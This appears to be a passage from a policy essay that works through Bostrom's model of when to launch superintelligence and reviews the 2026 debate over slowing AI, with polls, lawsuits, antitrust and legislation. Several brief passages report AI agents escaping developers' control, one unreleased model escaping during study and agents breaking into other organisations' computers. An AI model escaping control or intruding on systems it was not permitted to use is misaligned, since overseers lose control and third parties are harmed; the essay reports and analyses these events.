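People could also launch later, after researchers have made the system safer, though some of those now alive would die in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a safe launch, and P(t) the chance that a launch at time t kills everyone. The average number of years people can expect is

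E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t))/m₁

The part before the plus sign is the time people live before the launch. The rest is their chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the average life afterwards. Differentiating E(t) shows that waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

−P′(t) > m₀(1 − P(t)) − m₁

The left side is how fast the risk is falling. On the right, m₀(1 − P) is the rate at which people who would have benefited from a successful launch are dying, and m₁ is a small correction for the life people enjoy while they wait.

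Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls at a continuous rate of 30% a year, so that −P′ is 0.3P. With m₀ at 0.025 and m₁ at 0.0007, waiting is worthwhile while

0.3P > 0.025(1 − P) − 0.0007

Waiting raises average life expectancy until P, the risk from launching, falls to about 7.5%, which takes about 3.3 years. People would live 1,120 years on average if AI were launched at once, and nearly 1,200 if it were launched after 3.3 years. A ten-year wait would cut the risk to 1%, but 22% of people would die before the launch, and the average would be about 1,090 years, slightly worse than launching at once.

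In this model, both very fast and very slow safety research favour an early launch. If the risk of AI killing everyone starts at 50% and falls by 90% a year, the best delay is 1.7 years, because the risk is soon small. If it falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If it falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, despite the 50% risk, because waiting would reduce the risk too little.

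These delays are probably too short even if we accept the premise. Bostrom applies a 2.5% annual death rate to every year of life, although most people are young or middle-aged and have a low risk of dying soon. That rate would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but the actual number is 62 million, or 170,000 a day. With the actual rate of roughly 0.76%, the best delay in the example would be around seven years instead of 3.3.

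### Discounting, quality of life and the worst off

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic, one step at a time. The table shows the best delay for three combinations of starting risk and safety progress. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | 20% risk, falling 50% a year | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (years of life only) | 2.6 years | 8 months | No delay |
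| Each year counts 3% less than the one before | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 29 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 1.9 years | No delay | No delay |
| Extra years matter less to someone who already has many | 2.3 years | 1.1 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting the future makes people more cautious because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries they might gain. A better life after the launch makes them more impatient. If each extra year matters less the more years someone has, people have less reason to risk the decades they already expect. These assumptions hardly affect the best delay when researchers make quick progress. When progress is slow, the best delay ranges from zero to 29 years, so the model is little help to people who disagree about how to value the future. The delays also leave a lot of danger, with a 48% chance that AI kills everyone even after the 4.4-year wait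 in the bottom row.

According to Bostrom, giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch. Old and sick people can't wait for better odds, and people with hard lives have less to lose and more to gain. But if a life is more or less complete at 70, the best delay becomes much longer, because old people gain little from a launch and the young could lose most of a normal life.

He rejects the idea that a life is complete at 70. People may see little value in living much longer only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so.

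### Why a short, late pause does best

Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once researchers have a finished system that they can study and use in their work. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after the system is ready, then by 25% over the following year. After that it falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and then by 2% a year.

At these rates, the first 16 months of a pause cut the risk nearly in half. After that the risk falls by only 5% a year, so another five years would remove less than a quarter of what is left. The best pause therefore often ends when progress slows. If the system is ready now and the starting risk is 20%, the best pause is 16 months. If the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it is ready, the best pause is about nine months.

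If developers could also choose how fast to build the system, they would often do best to hurry. Bostrom sums up the strategy of building quickly and then pausing before launch as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the five-year scenario, developers would build the system immediately, pause for 16 months, and launch it 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

The case for hurrying depends on the burst of progress, but nobody has measured the speeds it assumes. Researchers plausibly learn more from a more capable system, and Amodei makes a similar argument about today's systems. But the model assumes that AI can kill everyone only at the launch. A system capable enough to teach researchers a lot might also escape while they study it, as one of OpenAI's unreleased models did in 2026. If that danger is large, people should do more of the safety work before they build the system.

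Bostrom also asks what happens if developers don't know how dangerous their system is. In his model, they start out treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. Each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. They launch early after a run of passes and keep working after failures. Testing improved the expected outcome in all eight scenarios, lengthening the average wait in four and shortening it in the other four. The gains were small, at most 3.6%, partly because he assumed infrequent, crude tests. The average risk at launch was still between 4% and 21%.

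These results favour an evidence-based exit criterion rather than a fixed date. But they depend on the assumption that the people in charge would hold back a system that failed, which may be too optimistic when a rival is a few months behind.

### How a badly run pause could do harm

In the models, a single decision-maker can set the launch date. In a section called "Theory of second best", Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm if nobody has that control.

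Some of the risks of pausing AI development are familiar from the debate over current proposals, such as work moving abroad, intrusive surveillance, a jump in progress afterwards and a pause that never ends. Others are political. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. If people ignore a call for a pause and no catastrophe follows, they may take the next warning less seriously. A campaign for a pause could also radicalise some of its supporters and lead AI companies to unite against safety researchers.

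A pause could also make the world more dangerous while it lasted. An exemption for national security would push AI work into the military, where there is less openness and more interest in destructive uses. If the pause caused a recession, people could become more hostile to one another. Everyone would face the dangers of existing AI for longer, when better AI might have reduced them.

A pause on AI could become permanent even if everyone acts in good faith. The people who control the launch will usually be neither very old nor very sick, so waiting for decades may be in their own interest. Their successors may then be in the same position and wait again. Bostrom thinks competition would normally prevent this, but a single international body might be able to keep postponing the launch.

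He therefore finds a pause by the leading company relatively attractive, since it ends by itself when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could more easily last too long, and a strictly enforced global ban could do so most easily. But he says the leader is at most a few months ahead, which isn't enough for the 16-month pause that often comes out best in his model. Pausing for longer than its lead would require rivals to cooperate, and he suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

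The warnings on this list are useful, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of them is to come true, and the models include only one, the longer exposure to existing dangers. In the models, the best pause becomes somewhat shorter if the death rate doubles once the system is ready. Bostrom adds that even a failed campaign could do some good, for instance by bringing more money to safety research.

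### Longer lives without superintelligence

DaystarEld, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, objects that Bostrom never estimates how likely people are to live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom's main results assume that the death rate stays the same until superintelligence is launched. He does accept that it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years.

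Smaller advances can also lengthen the best delay. If ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80, the limit in the simple calculation would fall only from 97% to 94%. But with a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay would rise from 8 months to 6.6 years.

Bostrom doesn't expect less advanced AI to lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. This doubt is reasonable for the near future, but it doesn't justify leaving the possibility of lower death rates from such AI out of the main results. Medical research with existing models could continue during a pause on training larger ones, so some of the benefits would still arrive.

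### Who would get the extra years

The models also assume that everyone shares the benefits. Several commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doubt this, because rich people or powerful countries might keep the treatments for themselves. If a safe launch gave 1,400 years to one person in ten and changed nothing for the rest, the average would be 176 years, and the limit on the risk would fall from 97% to 77%. If only one person in a hundred benefited, the limit would fall to about 25%.

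The average also doesn't show who would lose. In either case, most people would face the full risk of death and gain nothing. This weakens the argument based on giving priority to the worst off, because poor people are the most likely to go without treatment, as happened with insulin. The treatments might become cheap if superintelligence made everyone rich, but that is a further assumption.

Some commenters also worry about outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. The models don't include such outcomes, so they understate what people could lose.

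### Consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He admits that requiring the agreement of everyone on Earth would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence.

The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent and on the risk to others. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, and other patients don't die if the operation fails. Supporters of an early launch can reply that people who die during a delay haven't agreed to it either. But a launch would also endanger healthy people who would rather wait, and the Future of Life Institute's polling suggests there are many of them.

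Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom calls the paper's explicit restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", which would let Bostrom disown the recommendations readers take from the paper. Some readers did take it as advice. Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI 445*, summarised the message as "so we should go for it", though he added that a pause might make sense near the end. Philosophers often work out what follows from a premise they don't fully accept, and Bostrom may do the same. But he also states flatly that surgery is the appropriate comparison, without repeating that this depends on leaving out future generations.

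### Future generations

Leaving out future generations affects the best length of delay more than any other assumption. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting extinction risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. In the model, the extra wait cut the chance of extinction from about 19% to 6%, and people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

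People alive today also care about others, and Bostrom accounts for some of this. Grandparents may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake, and he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. Haggstrom replies that this covers only concern for people now alive, and that many people also want humanity to continue after them.

The models can't represent that wish, because they treat a 50% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of half of humanity. The commenter who reran the model also argues that most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of the population so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet a 97% risk of extinction is arguably worse, because extinction would leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replies that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance,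 and that such a plan would leave survivors and victims very unequal. The point about inequality is fair, but the other is less convincing, because launching a superintelligence that might kill everyone is also a deliberate act.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom himself argued that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction, because so many people could live in the future. If civilisation could last a billion years, cutting that risk by one percentage point would be worth 10 million years of civilisation on average, so a delay of a few decades would be trivial by comparison.

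The two papers start from different views about whose lives count, so they don't contradict each other. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's long future, the danger of waiting is that something else destroys civilisation first, so m₀ in the waiting rule becomes the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If that chance is 0.1%, the best delay rises from 3.3 years to about 14 in the example where the risk starts at 20% and falls at a continuous 30% a year. If the risk falls by only 10% a year, the best delay is 8 months for someone who counts only people now alive, and about 29 years for someone who counts everyone who might ever live.

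## Political costs of the AI slowdown campaign so far

Bostrom warns that a campaign for a pause could use up its supporters' credibility. AI companies and their critics have been raising alarms since 2019, so some of the political costs are already known. Calls for restraint have led to a lawsuit and hostility from officials, but there is little sign that the public has stopped listening.

### GPT-2 and the six-month letter

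In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so at first it published only a small version. Headlines described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release, and many AI researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions over the next nine months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers from Brown University had built and published their own copy.

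OpenAI had been more careful than the headlines suggested. It admitted it was unsure about the danger, called the staged release an experiment, and ended it within the year. Other researchers suffered only a small loss, nine months' use of the largest version of GPT-2. The restriction probably prevented little misuse, since outsiders could copy the model in a few months. Critics still bring up GPT-2 when a company holds back a model.

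The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter proposed a six-month pause but did not predict a disaster within that time, so nothing in it proved false when September came and nobody had paused. Elon Musk probably did the letter more harm by signing it and then announcing a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later. This made it easy to argue that he had wanted his rivals to wait while he caught up.

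Nobody seems to have measured whether either episode reduced trust in those who warn about AI. The closest evidence is a Pew Research Center finding that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, a period that includes the letter. ChatGPT became popular in the same months and probably explains much of the rise, and people can worry about AI without trusting the people warning about it. To detect a loss of trust, researchers would have had to survey the same people before and after each episode about whose warnings they believed.

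Some recent warnings are riskier for the people who give them. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes Jacob Coxon, a leading researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, as saying that without a slowdown there is a strong chance "we could all die in the immediate future". If AI keeps advancing at the same speed and no such catastrophe has happened in five years, opponents of regulation will often quote this warning.

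### Public support for slowing down

Polls from September 2026 show no sign that the public is tired of such warnings. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said "too quickly", as did 54% of Republicans.

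*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China, President Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but that Americans want to slow AI down rather than stop it.

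These answers are weaker support for a pause than they look. Nobody asked respondents what they would give up for slower progress. Many may have been thinking about their jobs, since respondents ranked protecting workers about as high as human control. The AP-NORC interviews took place within weeks of news that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, so the figures could fall as the news fades.

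The same survey shows a problem of legitimacy, in that many Americans want AI restrained but don't trust anyone to do it. Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

### Whether the companies are protecting themselves

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his first essay calling for slower progress. Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Critics soon said the companies wanted to shut out competitors.

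When Amodei proposed in June that the government should be able to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or using fear as marketing. In September the accusation came from officials. The head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce American competition law, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, though *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) makes clear that he was giving a personal opinion. The Trump administration has called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep new competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

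EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an article from The Conversation, explains how the leading companies could gain from a slowdown:

- A voluntary slowdown could put off stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence.
- Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller companies and Chinese ones.
- Companies that have spent enormous sums could turn to making a profit.
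- A safety pause would be a convenient excuse if models stopped improving.

The second point is the most convincing. Large companies can afford audits that new ones can't, and Amodei wants tighter controls on chips for China. The last point is hard to believe, because the models have kept improving quickly.

The first is doubtful in Amodei's case. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and in his November essay, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, he says that obeying a new AI law should not protect companies from being sued for the harm they cause. A company that wanted shelter from regulation would be unlikely to ask for that. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz judges that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

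Some employees had asked before their chief executives did. In July, more than 1,100 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the American government for a way to slow AI down if necessary, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Employees often own shares, so they aren't disinterested either, but their letter makes it less likely that the executives invented the concern that autumn.

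A self-interested person can still be right about a danger, so an accusation of self-interest is more useful for judging the details of a law than for judging whether the danger is real. People can check whether the law exempts small companies and whether the leading companies give anything up. The accusation's effect on policy so far is hard to separate from other influences, because Trump already opposed a slowdown.

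### Lawsuits for slowing down and for not stopping

AI companies now face lawsuits from people who want them to stop coordinating and from people who want them to stop building.

| Who sued in 2026 | Whom | Complaint | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, June | OpenAI | It misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and harmed children | No new models without outside oversight |
| Four subscribers, September | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI | They illegally agreed to slow down | Triple damages and an injunction |
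| Eight states, October | OpenAI | ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others | Penalties, and no self-improving models without assured alignment |
| Public Citizen and three other nonprofits, November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division | They endanger the public through unfair business practices | A halt to new models |

The case of subscribers to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude is the clearest documented cost of calling for a slowdown. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade.

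The subscribers' evidence is almost entirely public. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI needn't wait for one, and a day later its policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers say this shows that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

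The evidence for an agreement looks thin. Executives can each think that AI should slow down without promising one another anything, and companies can work together on safety without agreeing to delay a product. The subscribers' lawyer argues that private companies shouldn't settle AI safety among themselves. The subscribers don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

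An antitrust exemption looks unlikely under the present administration. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators tried to put a narrow one into the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. But Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to give such powerful companies one. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

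Antitrust experts mostly think the companies don't need a waiver to cooperate. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most members of an informal panel opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can already describe a plan to the Department of Justice or the FTC and ask whether it would be lawful. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests.

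That is reassuring about shared safety tests but less so about an agreement to delay new models. One panellist pointed to a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would endanger public safety. If courts apply the same reasoning to AI, companies may be unable to defend a joint delay by showing that it made people safer. They would then need a law requiring them all to wait.

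The nonprofits that sued in November think the companies have done far too little. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits rely on a California law against unfair competition and say they had to divert money from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. They point to cyberattacks by AI agents and the companies' own warnings, including Musk's remark that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". If a judge agreed to stop the most advanced models, the court would have to decide which models those were and what conditions would end the order.

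Before the nonprofits sued, OpenAI told Florida that it had already paused training its most capable models and that rules should apply to the whole industry, not just one company (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). By mid-November the judge had not ruled on Florida's request.

The subscribers and the nonprofits both used executives' public statements. Company lawyers may now advise their clients to say less about the dangers of AI, which would leave the public worse informed. This is still a prediction, and Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI two months after the subscribers sued.

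### China's response

Beijing dismissed the September statements as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Its foreign ministry said that confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI.

Amodei had made this response likely. He wrote in his essay that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and his plan would deny chips to countries that didn't put safety first. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a proposal to keep China behind. The argument may have helped Amodei with Americans who fear China, but any global agreement will need Chinese consent.

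The documented damage is small. Later in September, Trump and Xi Jinping still agreed to share information about AI dangers. The more serious worry, which nobody can test yet, is that Chinese officials will remember the essay if an American government ever proposes a joint pause.

### California's veto and Europe's delay

Two pieces of legislation offer a better test of whether early restrictions on AI have gone too far. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After lawmakers weakened the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

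Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He said it could give people a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI was developing, though he also said California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require developers to hire auditors or to be able to shut a model down.

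SB 53 also applies to models above 10²⁶ calculations, so the objection to judging models by size can't have been decisive. The main duties that disappeared were ones the large companies had fought. This suggests that the companies outlobbied the bill's supporters but doesn't prove it, because experts Newsom consulted after the veto had also recommended starting with transparency. One drafting flaw in SB 1047 was that nobody knew what reasonable care against an unprecedented catastrophe would involve, so a company couldn't be sure it had complied. The bill is hard to call premature, because it would have restricted very few models at first, and within two years OpenAI was halting its own training after its agents escaped.

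The fight over SB 1047 also helped to organise opposition to AI regulation. In August 2025 technology investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. The bill was only one of their reasons, but supporters of the next one will face better-prepared opponents.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is often cited as a case of regulating too soon. Its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them, after the Commission proposed waiting until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed to comply. The heads of more than 40 European companies had also asked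 for a two-year delay.

The EU delayed the AI Act's rules on uses such as hiring software partly because the timetable was badly planned. Lawmakers had fixed the start date before anyone had written the standards. Lobbying also contributed, but companies had a fair complaint that they couldn't yet interpret the rules. The delay is poor evidence about speculative threats, because biased hiring software is a documented harm. The Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models do address speculative threats, and they have applied since August 2025 without being postponed. The Commission can change the size threshold for the strictest of those rules without a new law, so they should be easier to correct than Europe's old limits on GM crops.

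### What waiting for proof has cost

Supporters of restraint think all these harms are small compared with the harm from delay. When they called for a pause in 2023, critics could say that no AI system had acted dangerously against its developers' wishes. In 2026, AI agents broke into another company and attacked government websites. The nonprofits say in their complaint that no other industry is allowed to treat unsafe products as inevitable.

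Some of them regard even Amodei's slowdown as a form of waiting. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car instead of slowing down a little. He calculates that if AI is six generations of models away from escaping human control, Anthropic's 14-day waits would delay that by a total of 84 days.

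The 2026 incidents show that the early warnings were right about the kind of danger, though so far not about its scale. They don't show that a pause in 2023 would have helped, because it would have ended years before anyone built the agents involved. More plausibly, governments lost three years in which they could have set up inspections and trained inspectors. AI companies also have far more money and customers than they did in 2023, so they are harder to restrain, as Collingridge would have expected.

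In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They want to reform institutions, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

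Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting who may build powerful AI can make society more fragile, because everyone comes to depend on a few companies. This fits the worry that restrictions protect market leaders. Building resilience also carries less political risk than a pause. If a government pays for better computer security and the feared attack never comes, people still have better security, and nobody has taken anything away from them.

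As in Wildavsky's argument, the weakness is that resilience works only if people can recover from the first serious failure. People recovered from the failures of 2026, but OpenAI was dealing with agents that people could still switch off. Supporters of a pause fear agents that people can't switch off.
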